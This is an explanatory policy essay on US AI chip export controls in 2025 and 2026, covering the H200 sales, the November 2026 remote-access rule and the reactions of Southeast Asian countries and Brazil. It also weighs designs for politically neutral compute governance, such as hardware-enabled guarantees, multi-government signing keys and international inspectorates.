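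It also means that several arguments about the rule can't be settled. Much of the case for the rule depended on whether BIS would have validated a careful Indian company in weeks or kept it waiting for years, and nobody knows which it would have done. Nor does anybody know what Washington would have asked of governments that wanted a higher cap, though an earlier deal gives some idea. Winter-Levy recounts that the Emirati company G42 got access to Nvidia chips after months of negotiation, during which it sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. Removing the equipment may have made its data centers safer, but commercial interest explains the partnership with Microsoft at least as easily as security does.

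The prediction that countries would turn to China is equally untested, because no country ever reached its cap. We also can't tell from the rule whether the caps would have reduced smuggling or just moved it to Ireland and Spain.

The comment period ran until mid-May, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) received 67 comments on a rule that covered every country. The bureau had also set up a public dashboard to show how much of its allowance each country had used, but last updated it on 15 January 2025, the day the rule appeared in the *Federal Register*.

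## What do the US rules since then show?

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration took until 2026 to work out a replacement. That year it adopted three measures and drafted a fourth, while talking openly about selling American AI to the world. These four measures help test how much chip controls depend on safety arguments.

### Selling the H200 to China

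On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that China could buy Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, which allows officials to approve a sale but doesn't require them to.

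A chip qualifies if it scores below 21,000 TPP and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes a second. An H200 scores about 15,800. BIS named no dangerous capability that starts at 21,000, and it seems to have chosen the limit to fit existing chips. AMD advertises about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the MI325X, which gives a TPP of about 20,900 (1,307 × 16), just under the limit.

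Some conditions are about security. Military uses are still banned, the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cited in Fudan University's analysis, argued that BIS would struggle to verify how a rival used the chips, so the sales could still speed up China's military modernization.

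Other conditions protect American customers. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from American buyers. China may receive at most half as many of a given chip as US customers have. BIS wrote that it wanted the conditions to keep China's computing from exceeding American capabilities or supply, which is a goal about staying ahead of China. An H200 in Shanghai is equally useful for designing a weapon whether Americans have bought one million H200s or ten million. The cap could still limit the danger in practice, because American customers would have to buy six million H200s, which are no longer Nvidia's best chip, before China could get the three million that would outweigh its own production until 2028 or 2029.

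The fee is harder to justify on safety grounds. Case-by-case review covers only chips shipped from the United States after an American laboratory has tested them there. An H200 shipped to Shanghai from Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial, as does one going to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. Revenue explains this pattern better than security does. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips mainly in Taiwan, and Washington can tax them if they have to enter the United States on their way to China. Security doesn't explain the restriction on Malaysia well, since US officials could probably monitor a chip there more easily than one in Shanghai.

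Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the charge as a 25% tariff. A tariff may be easier to defend in court than the 15% share of H20 revenue that the government had agreed with Nvidia, because US law forbids fees for export licences. In the accompanying proclamation (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave dependence on foreign chipmakers as a reason for the tariff, noting that the United States fully makes only about 10% of the chips it needs. That dependence might justify a tariff, but it doesn't show that Chinese buyers have become safer.

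### A draft that put a price on access

The draft rule that leaked in early March 2026 would have treated buyers according to how many chips they wanted, regardless of their country. The size of a purchase is a better guide to danger than the buyer's nationality, so in this respect the draft looked more like a safety measure than the administration's other chip rules did. But it would also have made investment in American AI a condition of the largest purchases.

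The government withdrew the draft on 13 March. One official had called it "a very, very early set of ideas", according to Fudan University, and the White House had disowned it. The episode shows that some officials thought investment was a reasonable condition for access, while others either disagreed or disliked the publicity.

The deals that the administration made in the Gulf are better evidence. In 2025 the Commerce Department authorized exports equivalent to as many as 35,000 Blackwell chips to two companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. During the same period the Emirates accepted security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI over ten years. The investment didn't make the chips safer, but it may not have been entirely in exchange for them, because the Emirates also had commercial reasons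 to invest in American AI.

### Exporting the whole stack

Three days after the withdrawal, another part of the Commerce Department, the International Trade Administration, announced a new phase of the American AI Exports Program. It invited American-led groups of companies to offer foreign buyers "full-stack" packages of hardware, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications. Some groups would keep a complete package permanently on offer, and others would form around a single deal. Both kinds could apply from 1 April to 30 June, according to the call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026), and the department intended to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal.

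The program's stated aim is American leadership. William Kimmitt, the under secretary in charge, said that this leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies around the world". One can also make a security argument for the program, because US officials can check a data center built and run by known companies more easily than chips that pass through a chain of resellers. But a careful Japanese or German operator would offer much the same protection.

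Foreign buyers are free to refuse the packages. The program would become coercive if countries that refused then found it harder to get licences for the chips alone. Licence applications are mostly confidential, so outsiders would find this hard to detect.

### What the November 2026 rule does

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. BIS disclosed in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Treasury's involvement fits an economic motive and the National Security Council's fits a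 security one, so the authorship is weak evidence of which one drove the rule. It suggests, though, that BIS's own specialists had less influence than usual.

The first part of the rule covers rented computing power. In May BIS had confirmed that Chinese-headquartered companies need licences to receive advanced chips wherever they operate, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains. But since 2009 BIS had held that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that couldn't buy chips in Malaysia could rent them there.

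Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data center providing more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

Morrison Foerster notes that operators can't avoid the limit by splitting chips among data centers, because BIS counts data centers networked to work as one together. A data center also needs a licence if it takes on such a customer after buying its chips. Those already serving one have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS will judge applications case by case.

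At 30% of their top speed, the rate Sastry and colleagues assumed, 760 H100s perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations a year. When BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, it expected models to become much more dangerous at 10²⁶ operations, which would take these chips 14 years. If better algorithms have halved the compute needed every eight months since then, the chips would still need about two years to train an equally capable model. But they could have trained DeepSeek's V3 model in about five months, since DeepSeek reported using roughly 2.8 million chip-hours on a chip of similar speed.

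The limit is therefore lower than it would need to be if the rule targeted only the most dangerous training. It fits a policy of making it hard for Chinese companies to build any strong model on rented chips. But BIS also wants to restrict running advanced models, and 760 chips could run many copies of a hacking agent at once.

The rule's second part requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to monthly reports. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. If a government tolerates evasion, the US government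 may restrict imports from that country, lower its status in the export-control system, or cut off companies that take part in the evasion.

BIS also made things harder for chip designers in countries that need licences. When a factory such as TSMC makes an advanced processor for a designer that BIS hasn't approved, BIS presumes the processor is a restricted AI chip, and the November rule removes some ways to rebut that presumption. The presumption deals with a real problem, since TSMC stopped supplying one customer in 2024 after a chip it had made turned up in a Huawei processor.

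BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and the control on the weights of advanced closed models. Poland and Kenya will no longer face the caps that the rule would have imposed on them.

### Diversion, advantage or bargaining?

| Feature of the November rule | Purpose it fits best | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for renting compute to Chinese companies | Closing a gap in the controls | It doesn't appear to cover data centers inside the United States |
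| Exemption for systems that recommend products or posts | Limiting the rule to security risks | The same chips could train other models |
| Licences for the four Southeast Asian countries | Preventing diversion | Buyers with no link to China need them too |
| Licences for Brazil | Unclear | BIS gave no reason specific to Brazil |
| Exemption for American buyers | Commercial advantage | US authorities can punish American companies more easily |
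| Stricter presumption for chip designers | Preventing diversion | It also hinders possible competitors to Nvidia |
| Import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion | Bargaining | The threat might improve enforcement |

The case for including the Southeast Asian countries is fairly strong. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that Singapore-based Megaspeed used subsidiaries in the region to move more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials who raided its subsidiary there found unused server racks with the processors missing.

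Brazil is harder to explain. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says the likeliest explanation is a data center under construction at the port of Pecém, which it links to TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance. If that is right, US officials were worried about a Chinese company openly using chips, which the rule's first part covers. They would not have needed to require licences from every Brazilian university and bank as well. A Brazilian official might also suspect a bargaining motive, because Trump put 50% tariffs on many Brazilian goods in 2025, partly over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. BIS could have reduced that suspicion by explaining its choice.

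The exemption for American buyers is the clearest sign of commercial advantage. Microsoft can put advanced chips in Malaysia without a licence, but a German or Japanese cloud company can't, however good its security. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given vetted companies from 18 allies much the same terms in Malaysia as vetted American ones, so the November rule favors American companies more. There is a security reason to treat American companies somewhat differently, because US prosecutors can reach their executives and records directly. But the charges against a co-founder of Super Micro suggest that American companies have been involved in diversion too.

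American data centers may also benefit from the remote-access control. BIS wrote it to cover chips that leave the United States or change use abroad, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent the same chips in Virginia. The US government can monitor a data center in Virginia more easily than one in Johor, but a dangerous model would be equally dangerous wherever a company trained it.

### How the five countries reacted

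In a statement on 16 November, Singapore's government called the country a trusted business hub with a strong rule of law and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. It was also discussing the details with US officials. Kirida Bhaopichitr, Thailand's vice minister for commerce, told CNBC that Thailand did not want to be a hub for moving chips to China and would look more closely at data centers. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule.

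These governments may be sincerely concerned about smuggling, but even if they thought the rule unfair, they would have reason to sound cooperative because BIS can downgrade their status.

In Brazil, President Lula's government was assessing the rule's effects, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, writes that the rule could affect the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer and the private data centers that Brazil is encouraging through a program called Redata. Queiroz also points out that the rule is a licence requirement, not a general embargo. Some early coverage made it sound stricter, such as C-Level Folha's *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips* (2026), which reported that the listed countries would not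 be able to get the most advanced chips. The Brazilian state would still need Washington's approval for a supercomputer it wants for its own research.

In parliament on 1 December, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, gave the most detailed answer. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he would accept a US condition that chips made by American companies in Malaysia go only to the United States. He would not accept similar conditions on companies from other countries, and he said Chinese companies must remain free to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets.

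Anwar's description doesn't match the published summary of the rule, which covers advanced chips entering Malaysia and has no condition that chips made there must go to the United States. He may have been describing separate trade terms or confusing them with the rule. He said he had raised the matter with Trump at a summit in Manila and with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. If the chip rule has become part of a wider trade negotiation, the bargaining explanation seems more plausible than it does from the text alone. Anwar has also given up little so far by setting his limit, since the rule's summary has no condition that Malaysia turn Chinese investors away.

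### What remains of the safety language

The Bureau of Industry and Security still makes some of the safety argument in its explanation of the November rule. It warns that advanced AI could help develop weapons of mass destruction, disrupt computer systems and spread disinformation. But it presents these as military and intelligence activities that threaten the United States, much as it did in October 2022. The explanation doesn't repeat the AI Diffusion Rule's warnings about non-experts making weapons or terrorists obtaining a leading model.

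The Bureau of Industry and Security has also started writing "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", following an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Safety researchers have generally used the word for AI far beyond human ability, often as part of a warning. The November rule uses it as the ordinary name for a type of American product, and in its press release the Bureau promises to promote "the global adoption of American technology" while protecting national security. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, which focuses on competition with China, said more directly in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would "help protect America’s lead in the AI race".

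The end of the control on model weights is better evidence than any of these words. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a model because of its hacking ability, and seven months later BIS removed the control, which was meant to keep such models from spreading. This changed little in practice, because BIS had never enforced it. But officials worried mainly about misuse would probably have kept the control or written a better one.

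If the chip controls had depended on safety arguments, they should have lost support once officials mostly stopped making those arguments. The record is mixed. Washington dropped the worldwide caps and loosened restrictions on H200 sales, but it also closed the rental gap, added five countries and threatened governments that tolerate evasion, and Congress moved toward stricter limits than the administration had chosen. The safety argument may have been important to the unusual breadth of the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered Switzerland and Kenya, but the core restrictions on China evidently don't need it.

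A critic could reply that earlier safety arguments made it seem normal for one government to ration computing power, and that it still seems normal now that those arguments have faded. That is possible, but the October 2022 restrictions were in place before BIS made much use of safety arguments. The reply also fits poorly with Chatham House's view that both the Biden and Trump administrations treated advanced chips as a geopolitical prize, to restrict or to bargain with. If they did so throughout, national security and commerce could have made the controls acceptable to Americans without much help from safety arguments.

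Foreign reactions support the same conclusion. In reported statements, officials from Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia talked about reputation, smuggling and investment, and none cited the danger of AI as a reason to accept US conditions. Anwar's reason, as quoted in the Straits Times, was that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted its semiconductor and electronics industries to advance.

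## Can chip controls be made politically neutral?

The US government wrote the November 2026 rule on its own, and the five countries it names can only comply, negotiate or look for other chips. Some researchers think a fairer system is possible, in which several governments would run the controls together and also be bound by them. Their designs are detailed, but nobody has built a complete version.

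### Three properties

A politically neutral control would have three properties:

- No single party can operate it alone. Changing the rules or switching off somebody's chips takes the agreement of several governments.
- Every party can check what it does, including inside other parties' data centers.
- The same rules bind everyone, including the governments that wrote them.

US export licensing falls short of neutrality in three ways: Washington decides alone, keeps most applications confidential and exempts American data centers. Other controls could fix some of these problems but not all. If Washington published the design of a location check and let foreign engineers test it, everybody could see how it worked, but Washington would still run it. If the United States and China ran a control jointly and inspected each other, they could still exempt themselves from limits they imposed on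 countries such as Brazil.

Even a control with all three properties might not be fair. A freeze on new AI data centers would apply equally to every country but favor the United States, which already has most of the compute. Sharing control protects governments from one another, but it does not protect companies or citizens when the governments agree.

### A second processor beside the chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, set out the most developed design, which began as an idea of their co-author David Dalrymple. It would work like this:

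1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, simpler computer called a guarantee processor. All data going to or from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can read it.
2. The guarantee processor signs statements about what the chip has done, using a secret key.
3. The processor carries a set of rules. It can simply report whether the chip has followed them, or it can block forbidden work, such as a training run above a certain size.
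4. The rules change only through a software update, and the processor accepts an update only if enough of the authorized parties have signed it.
5. Each update expires, perhaps after three months. A chip without a current one stops working or falls back to a short list of permitted uses. Otherwise an owner could avoid a stricter rule by never installing it.
6. If somebody breaks into the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the secret key. It can also blow tiny fuses that ruin the chip. This circuit is separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can set it off from a distance.

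The design and the software would be public, so engineers in any country could search them for backdoors. Inspectors could also take finished chips apart to see whether they matched the published design.

The fourth step makes shared control possible. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the check in a few lines of code. The processor compares each signature with a list of authorized signers, ignores duplicates, and accepts the update once it has counted the required number. An update can also change the list of signers or the number required, so whoever can get an update accepted can change how control is shared.

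A chip that only reports is less threatening than one that enforces rules, and easier to build. A reporting chip's enclosure only has to show afterwards that somebody opened it, because other governments can then respond. If the chip has to enforce a rule against its owner, the enclosure must disable it before the owner can get around the rule. Petrie and colleagues argue that reporting chips would give governments no new power to coerce. That is mostly right, although a government could still punish an owner who refused to report.

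Dalrymple's original, more ambitious idea was for the chips to enforce the rules by themselves, without any authority needing to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions couldn't work this way. A chip can't detect a malicious purpose, and nobody should trust a new kind of seal without occasional inspections, which require a register of owners and locations. Early versions would therefore give governments much of the information that critics of concentrated power don't want them to have.

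### Three governments with three keys

Suppose that the United States, China and a third bloc, perhaps a group of smaller countries voting together, each hold one signing key. If a decision needs *k* signatures out of *n*, any *k* holders can force it and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block it. With three keys, that gives:

| Signatures needed | Who can force a decision | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
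| 1 of 3 | Any one holder | Only all three together |
| 2 of 3 | Any two | Any two |
| 3 of 3 | Only all three together | Any one |

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests requiring every signatory to approve a new rule, but only a majority to extend expiring rules. With three signatories, a new rule would need three signatures and an extension would need two.

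If the United States proposed a rule that slowed chips running Chinese models, China could block it by refusing to sign. If two signatures were enough, the United States and the third bloc could impose the rule on China.

If China instead refused to sign anything until it got a concession, the other two signatories could extend the current rules and the chips would keep running. If extensions required all three signatures, China could stop every chip in the scheme by refusing to sign.

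The third bloc has less protection. If the United States and China want a stricter limit on training and the third bloc votes against it, the two countries can't pass the limit. But they can refuse to extend the current rules, which would stop every chip within three months, including their own. Carrying out this threat would hurt them too, but they could turn to chips from outside the scheme sooner than the third bloc could, so the third bloc would probably give in first.

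Two holders could also cheat by secretly signing an extension of the old rule after all three had agreed to a stricter one, then continuing to use the old rule in a hidden data center. Locking each signing key inside a guarantee processor that refuses to sign conflicting updates might prevent this, but the idea needs more research.

For permissions, requiring more signatures has the opposite effect. Suppose each data center needs a licence to keep its chips running. If the licence requires signatures from all three governments, any one of them can shut the data center down by withholding its own. If any one signature is enough, all three have to refuse to shut it down. A Malaysian company would be safest with the second arrangement, while somebody worried about a reckless laboratory might prefer the first. The effect of sharing control among several governments therefore depends on whether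 their signatures are needed to restrict an owner or to let the owner carry on.

Fallback rules would make all these threats less serious. Chips whose rules had expired could still work in small clusters or run models that governments had already approved as safe, so a hospital could keep using its diagnostic system while a laboratory would have to stop training. But governments couldn't reliably fix a mistake in the fallback rules, because an owner who benefited from the mistake could refuse the fix.

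### Proving use without revealing it

Every party has to be able to check the control, but no company wants a rival government reading its code. O'Gara and colleagues propose using a chip's hardware to make reports trustworthy. These reports would reveal only the property being checked, such as how much compute a developer used or what data it trained a model on. Outside auditors could also test a model without direct access to its weights.

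Counting compute across thousands of chips is hard because the same work can be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If A adds B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000. In the method Petrie and Aarne describe, each guarantee processor sends a log with the data, listing how much work each contributing chip has done. The receiver keeps only the highest figure for each chip, so it doesn't count the same work twice. At the end, the developer can show a signed certificate that the total was under the limit and keep everything else secret.

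A developer could try to get around a limit on training compute by training a model up to the limit, exporting it and importing it again as "data". One defense is to delay the use of unexplained data. If each training run may use at most 10²⁶ operations and such data is held for three months before use, a developer would need ten runs and about 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations.

Proving that something didn't happen is much harder. A country that wants to show it has trained no forbidden model has to account for all the work its data centers could have done. It also has to convince others that it has no hidden data centers, which no chip can prove.

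Chips also can't detect what a computation is for. A model that searches for software flaws does the same calculations whether its user means to repair the flaws or exploit them. So a neutral chip could limit the compute that goes into a model as good at hacking as the one Anthropic restricted in April 2026, but it couldn't distinguish users who should have the model from those who shouldn't.

Privacy protections also leave open who writes the rules that the chips enforce. O'Gara and colleagues want access to large-scale computing to depend on rules "agreed by democratic nations", so China would have no say in them. The same technology could also be used to support a treaty between rival countries.

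### What engineers can build

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware on a scale from usable now to speculative. Seven of the ratings are relevant to political neutrality.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Could several governments share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Ready now | Yes, but the United States runs its own |
| Physical inspection | Ready now | Yes, with inspectors from several countries |
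| Location checks using software | Near-term | Yes, if several governments run the servers |
| Register of chips | Near-term for a register, ready now for analyzing trade data | Yes |
| Flexible guarantees | Needs research and development | Yes, by design |
| Remote shut-off | Needs research and development; speculative politically | Yes, but no detailed design exists |
| Joint approval of each large training run | Speculative | Yes, that is its purpose |

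Ansari also concludes that the mechanisms best able to verify and enforce compliance raise the most severe political objections, and that better engineering alone can't resolve those objections. A remote shut-off, for instance, is powerful because it works even when a data center's owner objects, which is also why no government wants a foreign government to control one. This is one researcher's reading of the literature, not a survey of governments, but it fits China's reaction in the H20 dispute, when the mere possibility of a shut-off caused alarm.

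Most of the mechanisms in the table that were designed for governments to share are years away, while export controls run by one government work today. A government that feels it must act now will therefore tend to choose a control that isn't neutral, even if it would prefer a neutral one in the long run. The main exception is physical inspection, which is ready now and could be shared, but it takes many people and doesn't allow continuous monitoring of a data center.

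Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to add guarantee processors to their leading chips, and that older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced AI. If the designers started at the beginning of 2027, the whole process would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. Ansari thinks the concentrated supply chain that makes such controls possible could break up by about 2032, or might last until about 2036. There may therefore be enough time to put the controls in place before the supply chain breaks up, but not much to spare.

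Modifying the network cards that connect AI chips to one another would be quicker. Petrie and Aarne think an outside team with $10–100 million could develop a working version this way. That is little money for the AI industry, so the main obstacle is probably getting cooperation from chip designers and data center owners, who would still have to install it. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but that no longer looks achievable. In April 2026, Ansari reported that nobody had yet manufactured the design or tested it against physical attack.

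### Institutions to run it

Governments or agencies have to hold the signing keys, and somebody has to decide what happens to a country that cheats. Researchers and governments have proposed several arrangements, which differ most in who would write the rules.

In "Chips for Peace", a 2024 essay in *Lawfare*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies form a group whose members regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe AI, and keep chips from countries that would undermine these aims. Other countries could get access by adopting the safeguards. This would be fairer than present US policy in one important way, because American developers would also face rules. But the founders would write those rules before anybody else joined, so later members would have to follow rules they had no part in choosing.

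Gomes gives the most detailed account of an international inspectorate, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would check how much compute countries had used for training and whether developers had completed safety tests, mostly using logs that the chips produced automatically. It would investigate more closely after a missed report, an unusual pattern of use or a credible tip. A country that broke the rules would first have to fix the violation, then lose its certification, and finally face action by other governments. Gomes wants several governments to approve any shut-off. He also proposes tamper-evident records of every decision, rules that expire unless governments renew them, and seats for civil society groups.

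That would give the inspectorate most of the first two properties, but as Gomes acknowledges, it would have no export controls of its own. Its strongest penalty would be to ask member governments to cut off a country's chip supply, and few governments can do that. If the United States broke the rules, nobody could punish it in the same way.

Gomes suggests bringing in poorer countries by having development banks pay for governed chips in public health, farming and education. Regional bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur would check compliance, so that inspectors didn't all come from rich countries. The plan addresses lack of money, which holds back many countries more than licences do and which the other proposals mostly don't address. But the choice of bank would matter, because the United States is the largest shareholder in the World Bank and China is the largest in the Asian Infrastructure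 Investment Bank.

Such pilots would also put monitored chips in Kenyan hospitals while chips in Virginia remained unmonitored. Petrie and colleagues describe a similar plan in which Washington first requires secure hardware in foreign data centers under its export rules, and governments later adopt it for a treaty. Both plans start with the countries that have the least say. This makes commercial sense because those countries would get access to chips in return, but a government that has watched American restrictions grow since 2022 has little reason to assume the second stage will follow. Petrie and colleagues also relied partly on the AI Diffusion Rule, now mostly rescinded, to create demand for the hardware.

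The draft treaty MIRI published in 2025 comes closest to binding everyone equally. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in monitored facilities. At 30% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take almost seven years to reach the limit, so an unmonitored cluster couldn't do much harm. The cap is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek's V3, which took about three times as much compute and is far behind today's leading models. American companies would lose the most under the treaty, which makes it hard to see as a cover for American dominance. It could still be a cover for dominance by two countries, and MIRI concedes that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist.

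China has gone further than any of these researchers by setting up an organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Indonesia, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xi Jinping presented the organization as an answer to the call of the Global South. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said at the launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

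By November the organization had 38 founding members. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China had become the first country to ratify the agreement. The organization was not yet fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Its stated focus is practical partnerships and helping countries in the Global South build capacity.

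Brazil and Indonesia are both founding members, and both are on the US list of countries that need licenses. Two governments subject to the American rule therefore belong to a rival forum where they have a vote, though this doesn't show that membership influenced the list. It is unclear how much the vote matters, because the organization's published aims are cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", and it has no reported power to inspect data centers or license chips. Since it is based in Shanghai and China has offered members easier terms under its own draft export controls, a small country might reasonably see it as a club run by a second supplier.

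| Proposal | Can one party run it alone? | Can every party check it? | Do the same rules bind all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | No, but the founders could without other countries | Members could | Among members |
| International inspectorate | No, though its final penalty depends on chip suppliers | Yes, through logs and audits | Only if it covers American data centers |
| Development-bank pilots | Depends on the bank | Partly, through regional bodies | Not at first |
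| MIRI's draft treaty | No, but two countries would lead | Yes, if inspections and chip tracking work | Yes |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | It has no reported control over chips | No reported inspections | No reported limits on chips |

### Whoever supplies the next chip

Shared keys would govern the chips a country already has, but not its supply of new ones, which would still depend mostly on Nvidia and TSMC. Suppose Brazil belongs to a bloc with a key, so the US government can't switch off Brazil's data centers. The US government could still refuse to sell Brazil the next generation of chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that Brazil's existing chips would then be too old for frontier training in about three or four years.

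A treaty could make chip controls more neutral by guaranteeing supply as well as limiting use. Members that passed inspection would have a right to buy chips at the market price, and the US would need other members' consent to block a sale. Governments could also spread production across countries so that no bloc could make advanced chips alone, an idea that *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* raises briefly. But a new chip factory takes years and billions of dollars to build, and the US has been trying to bring more production home.

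### Hidden flaws

Publishing a chip's design is little use if the manufactured chip differs from it. Some cryptographers have suspected the US National Security Agency of planting weaknesses in two American encryption standards, both open to public inspection. A Chinese engineer would have good reason to wonder what an American company might hide in a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

Inspectors could take a random sample from the production line. If a factory slips in 1,000 altered chips and inspectors examine one chip in every 1,000, the chance that they pick at least one altered chip is

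1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Examining three in every 1,000 chips raises the chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips to about 95%. That would probably deter anyone who needed thousands of altered chips to train a forbidden model. But a thief might need only one to steal a finished model, and inspectors who examine one to three chips in every 1,000 would have a 0.1% to 0.3% chance of picking it. Sampling also works only if inspectors can recognize the alteration.

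Another option is to pass all of a chip's data through two guarantee processors, one American-built and one Chinese-built, and lock the chip if they disagree. Neither country could then secretly let its own chips break the rules. A country in neither bloc could trust the result unless it thought the two were colluding. The extra hardware might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of a chip's price, which governments could probably afford.

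However, this protects better against secret cheating than against sabotage. If the chip locks when the two processors' results differ, either country could shut down the other's data centers by hiding a flaw that makes its own processor return a wrong result on command. Both governments would also still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the results. Ansari's standard seems more realistic. It allows a neutral system to be breakable, as long as the system leaves evidence when a government breaks it. That may be enough for an agreement about reporting, but probably not for one that gives foreign governments the ability to shut off chips.

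### China's own chips

Rules built into Nvidia's chips wouldn't apply to Huawei's. China could sign an agreement, accept the guarantee processors in its imported chips and still train forbidden models on domestic chips. The United States would not accept that, so an agreement would have to cover Chinese factories too, with inspectors monitoring their output.

Extending the controls to Chinese chips is more feasible than it sounds. Huawei still makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, so for the next few years a secret Chinese project would start from a small base. Network cards with guarantee processors might also fit chips from different makers, and Petrie and Aarne think such additions could be especially useful in countries that can't buy Nvidia's newest products. Beijing might rather have its own chips inspected than depend on American ones, particularly if American factories had to admit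 Chinese inspectors in return.

US export controls make a US-China agreement on AI chips harder to reach, because they push China toward a separate supply chain. The longer the two countries wait, the more chips from outside the existing supply chain an agreement would have to cover.

### Why would the leader share control?

The United States has most of the compute and already controls the supply, so it would give up more than any other country by sharing control. Gomes argues that it might agree anyway, because companies dislike conflicting rules. Legislators in 42 American states introduced AI bills in 2025, and a single international standard would be simpler for chipmakers. This is a good argument for a common standard but a weak one for giving China a signing key, since the United States could write the standard itself.

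Fear of a catastrophe is a better reason for rivals to keep an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models two rivals that can keep an agreement or break it and race. The agreement could hold if winning the race is worth only about 1.5 times as much to each side as the present balance of power, breaking the agreement first gives at most a 75% chance of winning, and the race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.

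A simplified version shows what this means for the leader. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1, winning 1.5, and either losing or a catastrophe 0. Breaking the agreement is then worth

0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01,

almost exactly the same as keeping it. A government that was 90% sure of winning would get about 1.2 from racing, and would keep the agreement only if it put the risk of catastrophe above roughly 26%. With even odds of winning, racing is worth only about 0.7, and keeping the agreement is clearly better.

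The American lead is only months, so 90% looks overconfident. But the numbers matter less than what they imply about officials' sincerity. The more danger officials see in AI, the more reason they have to share control over it with a rival that would otherwise race. An official who warns of catastrophe but refuses any shared control must believe that the United States is very likely to win, that China would cheat without being caught, or that the danger is smaller than the warnings suggest.

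Fear of cheating is the most reasonable of these concerns, and it is a reason to prefer chips that report how they are used over chips that enforce limits. If every chip enforces a common rule and one government finds a way around it, the others remain restricted while that government gets ahead. It could even use its key to block the update that would lift their restrictions. If the chips only report, the other governments can respond as soon as they notice the cheating.

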